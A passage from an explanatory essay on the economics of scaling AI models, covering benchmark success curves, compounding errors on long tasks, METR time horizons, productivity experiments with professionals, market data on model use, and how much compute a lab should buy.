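The right-hand side is zero when b = 1 and negative when b is below 1, so returns to compute increase at first only if b exceeds 1. With b = 2, they increase until success reaches 25 percent. They always stop increasing before success reaches 50 percent, no matter how steep the curve is.

The average return to compute starts falling later than the marginal return. The elasticity of success with respect to compute is b(1 − P), which stays above 1 until P reaches 1 − 1/b. With b = 2, success per unit of compute therefore keeps rising until P reaches 50 percent, even though the gain from each additional unit starts shrinking once P passes 25 percent.

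Two points on the curve are enough to find b. The odds of success are 1 to 9 at 10 percent and 9 to 1 at 90 percent, which is 81 times higher, so compute must grow by a factor of 81^(1/b). That factor is 81 if b = 1 and 9 if b = 2. If a benchmark follows this curve and going from 10 to 90 percent takes more than 81 times the compute, b is below 1 and returns never increase. If it takes 30 times the compute, b is about 1.3, and returns increase only until success reaches about 11 percent.

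Every logistic curve has the same S shape on a logarithmic compute axis, including curves with b below 1, so an upward bend on such a graph is not evidence of increasing returns. On a multiple-choice benchmark, the analyst must subtract the score expected from guessing and rescale the rest to run from 0 to 100 percent before applying the test.

The test can also give different results for a benchmark and for the tasks in it. Suppose half the tasks reach 50 percent success at one unit of compute and the other half at 1,000 units, all with b = 2. Raising success on any one task from 10 to 90 percent takes 9 times the compute, but raising the benchmark average over the same range takes 4,000 times, from half a unit to 2,000 units. A customer who needs only one of those tasks could see increasing returns while the published score shows none.

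### Errors that compound over many steps

Long tasks multiply errors in the same way as long answers. Suppose a model has a probability e of making a fatal error at each step, independently of the other steps. It completes H steps with probability (1 − e)^H, and setting this to one half gives the 50 percent task length:

H = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − e) ≈ 0.69/e

Halving the error rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent doubles the length of task the model can complete, from about 69 steps to about 138. On a benchmark of single steps, its score rises only from 99 to 99.5 percent.

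*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this relation to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. Employers often pay people for their time, so the length of task a model can complete may be a better guide to its economic value than its accuracy on single questions.

The researchers then measured how well models carry out a long plan when they need no outside knowledge or planning of their own. They gave each model a dictionary pairing common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They tested seven models from two open families, Qwen3 and Gemma3, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters.

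All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 percent success within 15 turns. Larger models lasted more turns, and the benefit of size did not seem to shrink. Sinha's group declined to fit a scaling law because each family had at most four sizes. The comparison also uses model size, not training compute.

A steady error rate would have to be at least 4.5 percent per step to bring success below half within 15 turns. The models' error rates on the first step were much lower than that, so their accuracy must have worsened as they went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. The more errors the record contained, the more errors the model made at turn 100. Larger models coped better with long, error-free records, but size did not remove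 the effect of past mistakes. Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

In another test, each model had to add up the numbers assigned to many words in a single turn. The researchers looked for the most words it could handle while still getting the total right 80 percent of the time. Without written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six words. With reasoning, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These models are from 2025, and adding numbers from a list is much simpler than real work. Sinha and his co-authors call success on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

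The argument leaves out how much compute the extra accuracy takes. Suppose the error per step, e, falls with compute, C, as slowly as excess loss does on Hoffmann's fit, so that e is proportional to C^(−0.154). Task length H is then proportional to C^0.154. Each doubling of length takes about 90 times the compute, two doublings take about 8,100 times, and a tenfold increase takes about 3 million times. Compounding produces increasing returns to step accuracy, but returns to compute increase only if step errors fall faster than 1/C.

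They need not follow the loss exponent, because pretraining loss averages over all kinds of text and does not reflect post-training. The actual exponent, g, has to come from measurements of the task itself. If the step error is k/C^g, where k is a constant, the chance of completing a task with a fixed number of steps n is approximately

P = e^(−nk/C^g)

This is another S-curve. Going from 10 to 90 percent takes about 22 times the compute with g = 1 and about 500 million times with g = 0.154. Unlike the logistic curve, this curve always begins with increasing returns, which end when P reaches e^(−1 − 1/g). That is 14 percent with g = 1 and only 0.06 percent with g = 0.154.

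All these figures assume that errors are independent and never corrected. Long tasks are harder than the formula predicts when past mistakes cause new ones, as in Sinha's experiment, and easier when the model can correct its mistakes. A model that makes an error on 1 percent of steps but corrects nine out of ten errors has an effective error rate of 0.1 percent, which extends its 50 percent length from 69 steps to 693.

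Errors may also be concentrated in certain tasks. A model might never fail on half of its tasks but fail on 2 percent of steps in the other half. Its average error rate would be 1 percent, but it would complete about 62 percent of 69-step tasks, compared with 50 percent if errors were spread evenly across tasks. Its success rate would also never fall below half, however long the tasks became. The average error rate alone therefore can't predict performance on long tasks.

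### Predicting scores from loss or compute

Developers would like to estimate a large model's task scores from small training runs, as they do with its loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) checked how often this works, using 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. It found a straight-line relation between task score and a simple transformation of the loss on only 18 tasks, or 39 percent. On the others, scores rose suddenly, fluctuated, showed no trend, or got worse as the loss fell. The paper counts a sudden rise as irregular even if an S-curve would fit it, so 39 percent understates how many tasks follow some regular curve.

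The trend could also depend on details of the experiment. On a test of conversational questions, models trained on the RedPajama collection looked better than models trained on C4, a set of web pages, when the researchers measured loss on C4, but the order reversed when they measured loss on program code. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell with scale in one group's experiments but followed a clean trend in another's.

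Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, obtained much better predictions by skipping the loss. They carried out 130 experiments at Apple, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and tested them on 12 benchmarks. After adjusting for guessing on multiple-choice tests, they fitted accuracy Q directly to training compute:

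−ln Q = A/C^α

A and α are constants for each benchmark. This is the same curve as for compounding errors, with A in place of nk and α in place of g, but the researchers chose it because it fits and propose no mechanism for it.

They fitted the curve to runs with up to 6 × 10^21 operations and used it to predict runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The error averaged 2.0 percentage points and ranged from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on school mathematics problems. In a separate comparison, predicting accuracy directly from compute gave an average error of 1.5 points. Predicting the loss on the correct answers first, then accuracy from that loss, gave errors of 4.4 to 4.7 points, because errors in the first prediction carried over into the second.

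The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. Krajewski's group used a single training recipe and left out results less than 5 points above chance, which were too noisy to fit. Their method can therefore predict how a score will improve once a model has begun to succeed at a task, but not when models will first succeed, because before then there are no results clearly above chance to fit. They also extrapolated to only 6.7 times the compute, a small step compared with the 70-fold increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4. OpenAI extrapolated further in one case, predicting GPT-4's average performance on a set of coding problems from models trained with as little as a thousandth of the compute, although individual problems did not always follow the trend.

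Training data also matter. When Krajewski's group trained models only on C4, scores on general questions still followed the curve, but scores on code and mathematics stayed near chance. Loss is most informative when the data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) summarises research finding that models with equal loss then have equal capabilities, and calls this the "perplexity-capability correspondence". But this correspondence can't be used to predict which capabilities a lower loss will bring, and models with equal loss can differ in ability if their data or post-training differ. The loss forecast can also fail. In experiments with models of 4 million to 34 million parameters, Lourie and Cho's group found no reliable scaling law after trying 16 combinations of training settings at each size, and needed 256 to get an accurate one.

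Customers use models after post-training, which varies widely among developers. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, therefore asked what score the best post-trained models reach for a given amount of pretraining compute. They gathered results for about 7,000 model versions on six benchmarks. For each benchmark, they fitted an S-shaped boundary against the logarithm of compute that 98 percent of models should score below. At 10^24 operations, the boundary is 83 percent on an instruction-following test, 54 percent on hard competition mathematics and 42 percent on graduate-level science questions.

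To see whether these boundaries last, the researchers fitted them to models from one period and checked them against models from the next. The share of new models scoring below the boundary differed from its target by 2.2 percentage points on average. A single cut-off that ignored compute missed by 3.6 points, so accounting for compute reduced the error only moderately. The check covered only the range of compute that both periods had in common, so it doesn't show how well the boundaries predict the scores of larger models.

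Mathematics was the main exception. Over the whole dataset, the estimated boundary for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3 to 94 percent on the competition problems. On MMLU-Pro, which relies more on knowledge, it rose from 15 to 52 percent. Newer models of a given size may have trained on more text, so better methods may not explain the whole rise. Still, a developer who chose a model's size from the early mathematics scores would have greatly overestimated the size required.

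### Time horizons and capability indices

The evaluation group METR measures task length in human working time instead of steps. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has each model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the logarithm of the human time. A model's time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50 percent.

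A model with a 12-hour time horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 12 hours. The horizon does not measure how long the model can work, and the model may still fail at shorter tasks. If the risk of failure were the same for every hour of human work, the model would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of just under 4 hours and 99 percent of the time on tasks of about 10 minutes.

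In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228, including 31 tasks that would take people at least eight hours, up from 14. In March, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, compared with about five for Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the set has few very long tasks, the human times for many of those are guesses, and the best models already solve nearly all the other tasks.

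METR published another update on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that requires judgement than at coding. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. According to the same article, the doubling time in METR's original chart is four months. If time horizons grew at that pace from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, the best models would reach about 60 hours by late November 2026, but this figure is extrapolated from one very uncertain estimate.

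The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variant. But a systematic error as large as the differences between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, and counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28 to 47 percent.

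Multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor does not add the same difficulty for models either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, so the tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes added much less difficulty than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

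The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, covers a wider range of skills than the time horizon but gives up the unit of time. Two models fix its scale: Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scores that Epoch AI published for models released up to December 2025 include these:

| Model | Release | Score | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 114.6 to 132.7 |
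| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o3 | April 2025 | 146.8 | 143.9 to 148.9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 | 151.5 to 158.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 152.0 | 149.0 to 157.0 |

Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score at that time, but its range overlaps with GPT-5.2's, so their order is uncertain. Scores also change between editions. For example, o3 has 146.8 here and 149 in Lorica's 2026 comparison. To convert a five-point gain into additional completed tasks, an analyst needs a separate curve for each kind of task, because the same gain can raise the score a lot on a benchmark near 50 percent and hardly at all on one near 0 or 100.

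## What a better model is worth to its users

Completing more tasks makes a model more valuable only if its users need those tasks done. Imagine lining up everything a user might give to a model by required quality, the lowest model quality at which the user gets any value. A model of quality Q can do every task up to that level. A small improvement adds the tasks just above it, so the improvement is worth whatever those tasks are worth. This is the marginal task value, v(Q), and it is the slope of total value V:

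dV/dQ = v(Q)

Value accelerates with quality where the next tasks are more numerous or more valuable than the last, and flattens where they thin out. Suppose a law office has three groups of tasks, each spread evenly over a range of required quality:

| Tasks | Required quality | Value per year | Value of a 0.1 gain in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form letters | 1 to 2 | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Contracts | 2 to 3 | $1,900,000 | $190,000 |
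| Court filings | 3 to 4 | $400,000 | $40,000 |

Raising quality from 2 to 3 increases total value 20-fold, from $100,000 to $2 million. Raising it from 3 to 4 increases total value only 1.2-fold. With Hoffmann's exponents, the first step takes about 14 times the compute and the second about 6.5 times. Value therefore grows faster than compute while the model is learning to draft contracts, but much more slowly once it moves on to court filings.

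The elasticity of value with respect to quality, m, is Q·v(Q)/V(Q), the marginal task value divided by the average value per unit of quality so far. One more unit of compute adds value in proportion to v(Q)·Q/C. Since C grows as Q^6.5, this added value rises only where v(Q) grows faster than Q^5.5. In the law office, that happens only at quality 2, where the contracts begin. Within each group of tasks, the marginal task value is constant, so each further unit of compute adds less value than the one before.

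Real models learn tasks in different orders. Post-training can improve a model's code without improving its translations, so two developers with the same compute may reach different groups of customers first.

### Weak links and the end of checking

Some kinds of work reward the last few points of reliability most. The economist Michael Kremer modelled one of them in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), which takes its name from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In a simple version, a product takes n steps, and one bad step spoils it:

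Y = B·q₁·q₂·…·qₙ

Y is the expected value of the product, B is its value if every step succeeds, and each q is the chance that one step succeeds. If a model does all ten steps of a $1,000 product and its success rate per step rises from 90 to 99 percent, the expected value rises from $349 to $904.

The gain is much smaller if the model does one step and people do the other nine, and it shrinks further if those people are less reliable. The same improvement adds $82 if they succeed 99 percent of the time at each step, but only $35 if they succeed 90 percent of the time. At 90 percent, even a perfect model could not raise the expected value above $387.

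Users also save money when they can stop checking a model's output. Suppose a person can do a job in an hour for $60. A model does it for almost nothing, but a person then spends 20 minutes checking the result and redoes any failed job from scratch. An uncaught error costs $1,000.

| Model's success rate | Cost with checking | Cost without checking | Saving from the cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
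| 90% | $26.00 | $100 | $34 |
| 95% | $23.00 | $50 | $37 |
| 98% | $21.20 | $20 | $40 |
| 99% | $20.60 | $10 | $50 |
| 99.9% | $20.06 | $1 | $59 |

Each percentage point added to the model's success rate saves 60 cents between 90 and 95 percent, and $10 between 98 and 99 percent. The total saving can never exceed $60, so this faster growth ends abruptly. It also begins later when errors cost more. If an error costs $10,000, checking is worthwhile until the model succeeds about 99.8 percent of the time. An employer would need a great many test cases to be sure of a failure rate that low.

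Making a system accurate enough that people can stop checking its work may cost more than it saves. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that chooses how accurate a system to pay for. Each gain in accuracy costs more than the last, because the inputs to training have diminishing returns, so the firm often stops at partial automation and pays people to finish the work. The researchers applied the model to 420 tasks that involve computer vision and used a survey of 3,778 experts to find out how accurately each task has to be done. For individual firms, it made economic sense to automate work that accounts for about 11 percent of the pay for these tasks, and most of the saving came from partial automation.

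When many firms share one system, the fixed cost of development is spread across more users, so more tasks become worth automating and firms choose more accurate systems. The last few points of accuracy may therefore be a good investment for a supplier with thousands of customers, even if they would be a poor one for a single office.

### Human bottlenecks

A faster model does little to speed up the parts of a job it does not do. If a software team spends 30 percent of its time writing code, doubling its coding speed cuts total time by 15 percent, making coding ten times faster cuts it by 27 percent, and making coding instant cuts it by 30 percent. *Faster code is not the same as better software delivered sooner* (Hale, 2026) describes this pattern in the software industry, where firms mostly use AI to write code faster and have not sped up the rest of development to match.

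In a survey by the software company Atlassian, the share of developers who said that AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68 to 26 percent in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Only 28 percent noticed less friction in their work than before AI. Engineering leaders reported spending more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did.

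Models improved over that year, so worse models cannot explain the drop. Time spent on review could explain it. So could a change in what developers compare against, since those who have used AI for two years may no longer have a clear idea of how long their work would take without it.

### Merali's experiments with professionals

Surveys record impressions and do not measure how output changes with a model's training compute. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) reports a first estimate from an experiment. Merali hired 300 professional translators through two freelancing sites to translate English texts into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each translated one text unaided and then five more, either alone or with one of 13 models assigned at random. Each text took about ten minutes. Three experienced translators graded the results out of 7, and a grade of 6 or more earned a $2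 bonus.

Access to any model cut translators' average time by 31 percent, from 601 to 414 seconds. Across models, Merali found that a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with 12.3 percent less time, a grade 0.25 points higher and 16.1 percent higher earnings per minute. The same increase cut time by 21.1 percent for translators who had been slower than the median on the unaided text, but by only 4.9 percent for the faster half. An agency with fast translators therefore has much less reason to pay for a larger model.

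A second paper by Merali (2025), *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, extended the design to more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. The 13 models ranged from Llama-2 to GPT-5. The tasks took 26 minutes on average and included revising financial reports, analysing experiments and making project charts. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 if experts graded it at least 5 out of 7.

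People with a model earned 81 percent more base pay per minute than people without one, and their grades were 0.6 points higher. Including bonuses, their earnings per minute were 146 percent higher, although this figure depends on the size of the bonus and the grade that triggered it. People also took about 8 percent less time for each year later their model was released.

Merali attributes 56 percent of that yearly gain to compute and counts the rest as algorithmic progress. The split relies on a separate estimate that ten times the compute cuts task time by about 6 percent. Training compute grew about sixfold a year, so compute alone would cut task time by 4.8 percent a year. The split is very uncertain because the compute estimate has a p-value of about 0.31, meaning that if compute had no effect, chance would still produce an estimate at least that large almost a third of the time. The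 data are compatible with compute contributing none of the gain or all of it. Newer models also tend to use more compute, so the 6 percent may include some of the benefit of algorithmic progress.

The gains varied greatly with the kind of task. Using a model raised total earnings by $1.58 a minute on analysis and writing tasks, but by only $0.34 on agentic tasks, which required several steps with outside tools such as spreadsheets and email. A year of model progress cut the time taken by 10.7 percent on analysis and writing tasks and by 4.8 percent on agentic tasks. Neither agentic effect could be distinguished from zero. Participants could use the models only through a text chat, without the tools that agents have, so the agentic results are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026, which can operate spreadsheets and email themselves.

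Merali also graded the models' work on the analysis and writing tasks without human help. Ten times the compute raised the grade by 0.51 points, and the best models scored above 6, compared with 3.5 for unaided people. But people who used a model scored about 4.35 regardless of which one they had. They improved weak models' drafts but made strong models' drafts worse.

The bonus rule gave participants no reason to aim higher than a 5, but it does not explain why the average was only 4.35. The better models saved these users time but did not improve the work they handed in. An employer who used the best model's answers directly would have received much better work, so getting most of the value of the extra quality would have required taking the person out of the task.

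These results give a rough estimate of m. Among the translators, ten times the compute raised output per minute by 14 percent and earnings per minute by 16 percent, so the elasticity of each with respect to compute is about 0.06. Dividing that by Hoffmann's κ of 0.154 gives an m of about 0.4. The same calculation for speed in the second experiment gives an m of 0.2. Constant returns to compute would require an m of 6.5.

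The two experiments probably understate m for the whole market. Merali gave people tasks they could already do and measured how much faster they did them. A model may be worth far more when it does work that no earlier model could do, and an experiment with a fixed set of tasks leaves out that gain.

### From 8 percent a year to 20 percent a decade

Merali used the second experiment to forecast that AI could raise US productivity by about 20 percent over a decade. The forecast adapts a calculation by the economist Daron Acemoglu, whose *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) is the best-known case for modest gains. Acemoglu multiplies three quantities:

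productivity gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × labour's share of their cost × share of labour cost saved

With 19.9 percent of tasks exposed, a labour share of 57 percent and a saving of 27 percent, the gain is 3.1 percent. Acemoglu then counts only the exposed tasks that firms could profitably automate within ten years, a little under a quarter of them, which lowers the gain to about 0.7 percent. He also expects smaller savings on tasks that are harder for AI to learn than those in the early experiments. That adjustment brings the gain close to the 0.5 percent that Merali cites in a summary of the research, *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts*.

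Merali keeps the first two numbers and replaces the third. People with a model produced 1.81 times as much per minute as people without one. If task time keeps falling by 8 percent a year, after five years, the midpoint of the decade, people with a model will produce 2.75 times as much as those without, a gain of 175 percent. Multiplying 19.9 percent by 57 percent and by 175 percent gives 19.9 percent. A similar calculation in the translation study gave 6.9 percent.

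The 20 percent figure is wrong because it puts a 175 percent gain in output per minute into a formula that calls for a cost saving. Somebody who produces 2.75 times as much per minute needs 36 percent of the time for the same work, which saves 64 percent of the labour cost. With 64 percent in the formula, the productivity gain is 7.2 percent. Labour on exposed tasks makes up 11.3 percent of all costs in this calculation. Even if AI did all of it for free, productivity would rise by about 13 percent, as long as the economy kept the same mix of tasks, which Merali assumes.

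The forecast also leaves out Acemoglu's limit on profitable automation, because Merali expects the cost of running models to be negligible next to professional wages. If firms could profitably automate only a quarter of the exposed tasks, the forecast would fall from 7.2 percent to 1.8 percent, still more than three times Acemoglu's estimate. The largest omission that could raise both estimates is research. Neither calculation includes the productivity gains that could come from AI speeding up science or leading to new products.

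### What developers choose to buy

Customers' spending is a check on these estimates, since it covers all the tasks they actually give to models. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that businesses' annual spending on direct access to models rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in the first half of 2025. Even growth this fast may not keep up with spending on compute. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (April 2026) cited a report that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had privately questioned whether the company could fund its future compute contracts unless revenue grew faster.

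Total revenue also combines the effects of better models, lower prices and new customers. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* separates growth in ChatGPT's users from growth in use per person. Between June 2024 and June 2025, messages grew faster than weekly users, so the average user was sending more of them. Web traffic then stayed flat for at least some months from September 2025.

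According to an October 2026 estimate in EconoTimes' *Estimate Finds a Weaker Link Between Model Intelligence and Developer Traffic* (2026), developer traffic grows 20 percent for each 10-point rise in a model's intelligence score, down from nearly 69 percent in late 2025. In logarithmic terms, the link is about a third as strong as it was. EconoTimes warns that this is a correlation and gives no method for the estimate. The score's points are also arbitrary in size, so neither figure is an elasticity.

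Developers on OpenRouter, a marketplace offering hundreds of models, have also shifted away from the leading ones, a trend The Information covers in *Leading-Edge AI Models Are Losing Their Allure With Developers*. 李, in *AI模型遭遇消费降级*, cites the outlet's finding that the top ten high-performance models' share of use fell from 55 percent in early 2025 to 14 percent in the third quarter of 2026. In *Model release exhaustion*, an investor's blog post, Tunguz calculates that the six models behind most of the remaining use deliver about 77 percent of frontier performance at 2.5 percent of the cost of Claude Fable 5.

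One explanation is that cheap models are already good enough for most everyday tasks. *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?* (Selland, 2026) tests this idea, which comes from the management scholar Clayton Christensen's argument that market leaders become vulnerable when they supply more performance than mainstream customers can use. Selland found that about 80 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter went through models priced below $1 per million input tokens, and 3.3 percent through models priced at $5 or more.

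However, token shares understate the value of the expensive models. If the cheap group charged an average of 20 cents and the expensive group $5, both would bring in about the same revenue. OpenRouter's customers may also be unusually sensitive to price, since a company that has settled on one lab's models can buy from that lab directly.

How much quality users need depends on what they do. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers on OpenRouter chose models close to the frontier, while much less capable models dominated translation and role-play. In terms of the law office, programmers in 2025 still had valuable tasks just beyond the ability of current models, while most people who wanted a translation did not. Customers also kept moving to better models, so the average price per token had hardly changed, even though the cost of matching a leading 2023 model had by then fallen about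 1,000-fold.

Users still switch to new models quickly. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, reports that most AI traffic on the software platform Vercel goes to models less than two months old. This is compatible with the shift to cheaper models, because many new releases are cheap. Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, saw messages per user rise in every industry it studied, by 47 percent in software and 54 percent in media and advertising. It credits better models, although it has a commercial interest in that explanation. More messages could also mean that users had to correct the model more often.

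### Value to users and income for a seller

A model can save its users a lot of money and earn its developer very little. Suppose the best model saves a firm $10,000 a year, and a rival that costs $100 saves it $9,000. The firm will pay at most $1,100 for the best model. If the rival improves until it saves $9,900, the most the firm will pay drops to $200, even though the best model is as useful as before. The developer's income depends on its model's lead because the firm can get the rest of the savings from the rival.

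Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, build this dependence into a model of the AI industry in which each seller's market share rises with its capability relative to its rivals'. At equal prices, the share is proportional to capability raised to a power θ. With two equal sellers and θ = 2, a seller that doubles its capability raises its share from 50 to 80 percent. If both double, each keeps 50 percent. A seller deciding alone therefore sees a large return to a better model, but the two sellers together may gain no revenue.

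Some of the market data support this. Demirer and colleagues found that the leading model on OpenRouter usually held first place for only a few months. New versions of Anthropic's Sonnet mainly took customers from older versions, so the new versions' traffic overstates how much they added to the company's sales. But open models accounted for less than 30 percent of tokens, even though they were about 90 percent cheaper than closed models with similar benchmark scores. Buyers were evidently paying for something the benchmarks did not measure, perhaps reliability or convenience. This lets a seller keep some income even when its model does not have the highest scores.

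Lower prices do not clearly raise revenue either. Demirer and colleagues estimate that a 1 percent price cut increases use by slightly more than 1 percent, which leaves revenue almost unchanged. Zhang and Zhang expect a much stronger response, because cheaper tokens encourage developers to build agents that use far more of them. Demirer and colleagues' estimate does not rule this out, because it measures responses to day-to-day price changes at individual providers, and developers need more time than that to redesign their products.

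### Convex value as an assumption

Some economic modelers simply assume that value accelerates as AI models improve. Zhang and Zhang set the returns to scale in producing AI capability at 1.3, so doubling both compute and data multiplies capability by about 2.5. They accept that scaling up brings diminishing reductions in loss, but argue that the economic value of lower loss accelerates when models cross thresholds such as learning to reason or write code. They draw on the literature on emergent abilities for this argument, and do not estimate the 1.3 from data on revenue or output.

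Emergent abilities are weak evidence that value grows as compute to the power 1.3, because even a real jump in ability gives increasing returns over only part of its range. If value did grow that fast, m would be about 8.5 using Hoffmann's exponents, roughly 20 times the figure from Merali's experiments with translators. The true figure for the market could lie anywhere between the two, because Merali's experiments leave out newly possible tasks.

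Readers can test how much Zhang and Zhang's assumption matters, or Hao and Merrill's assumption about customers, by rerunning the model with returns below 1 and checking which conclusions still hold.

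## What compute costs and how much a lab should spend

A lab can gain from buying more compute long after returns start to diminish. In *Scaling AI*, Lohn (2023) estimated how many programming problems a GPT-style model would solve at different training budgets. A $10 million model would solve about 65 percent, a $100 million model 75 percent, a $1 billion model 80 percent and a $1 trillion model 90 percent. Each extra percentage point therefore costs an average of $9 million at first, then $180 million, then about $100 billion. A lab that could earn $300 million from each point should build the billion-dollar model but stop far short of the trillion-dollar one.

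Lohn also thought that diminishing returns were already slowing the growth of the largest training runs. Later data show no lasting slowdown. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020.

### The spending rule

A lab makes the most profit when it buys compute until the value added by one more unit equals the price of that unit. Suppose value is V = B·C^s, where C is compute, B is a constant and s is the elasticity of value with respect to compute (the product mκ from the earlier formula). If compute costs p per unit, profit is B·C^s − pC. Setting its derivative to zero gives

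s·B·C^(s − 1) = p, and so C* = (sB/p)^(1/(1 − s))

C* is the most profitable amount of compute. Here is an example with s = 0.5, in which value is $100 million times the square root of C and each unit costs $5 million:

| Units of compute | Value ($m) | Cost ($m) | Profit ($m) | Value of one more unit ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 500 | 125 | 375 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 5.0 |
| 144 | 1,200 | 720 | 480 | 4.2 |
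| 400 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 2.5 |

The lab should buy 100 units. Returns diminish from the first unit, so a lab that stopped when returns began to diminish would buy nothing. A lab that kept buying as long as total value covered total cost would buy 400 units and make no profit.

Multiplying both sides of the first equation by C shows that the best budget, pC*, equals s·V. A lab with s = 0.5 should spend half the value of its model on compute, and one with s = 0.15 should spend 15 percent.

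The formula for C* also shows how the lab should respond when compute gets cheaper. The best amount of compute varies as p^(−1/(1 − s)) and the best budget as p^(−s/(1 − s)), so a halving of the price has these effects:

| s | Best amount of compute | Best budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 2.3 times | 1.1 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 32 times | 16 times |
| 0.9 | 1,024 times | 512 times |

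Cheaper compute raises the best budget for any s between 0 and 1. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes this pattern across the industry, with efficiency gains cutting the cost of computing but usage growing faster than costs fall, so total spending keeps climbing. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in the 1860s that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

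The table also shows how much a plan depends on the estimate of s. If two labs agree on every price but one estimates s at 0.5 and the other at 0.8, the factors by which they raise their budgets when the price halves will differ eightfold.

### Why increasing returns leave no best budget

With s = 1, profit is (B − p)·C, so the lab should buy either nothing or as much as it can. With s above 1, the spending rule gives the worst budget. Suppose value is C^1.5 and each unit costs 3, both in millions of dollars. The value of one more unit equals its price at four units, where the lab earns $8 million and spends $12 million. That $4 million loss is the largest it can make. The lab breaks even at nine units and makes a $16 million profit at 16 units, and its profit keeps growing as it buys more.

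The budget then has to depend on something outside the formula, such as the supply of chips, investors' patience or the number of customers. As the market fills up, s drops below 1 and a best budget exists again, but it is much larger. A small lab in such a market might lose money at every budget it can afford while a large one makes a profit. That would fit Ord's picture of a few companies each investing as much as they can, although diminishing returns with a high s would also produce very large budgets.

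### Paying once to train and every time to run

A developer pays to train a model once but pays to run it every time someone uses it. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, and running it takes about 2N per token. Running Chinchilla on 4.2 trillion tokens, three times as many as it was trained on, would therefore take as much compute as training it did.

Under Hoffmann's recipe, the best number of parameters grows as the square root of training compute, so the cost of running the model per token does too. Lohn concludes that spending 100 times more on training makes the model 10 times as expensive to run. If GPT-4 had followed this recipe with a $100 million training budget, its output would have cost about 24 cents per thousand tokens, twice what OpenAI charged. Lohn estimates that a smaller model using lower-precision arithmetic would have cost about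 4 cents.

Developers can therefore save money by training a smaller model on more text than Hoffmann's recipe calls for. According to the refit by Besiroglu's group, a model with half of Chinchilla's parameters reaches the same loss if it trains on 2.6 times as much text. Training takes 30 percent more compute, but running the model takes half as much per token, so the smaller model becomes cheaper overall after about 2.5 trillion tokens of use. A lab that expects more use than that should choose the smaller model, even though it looks inefficient on a graph of loss against training compute.

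Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Hardware accounts for only a small part of that drop. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen by about 49 percent a year since 2023, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. The rest comes from better algorithms, smaller models and competition among sellers.

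### Train once, deploy many

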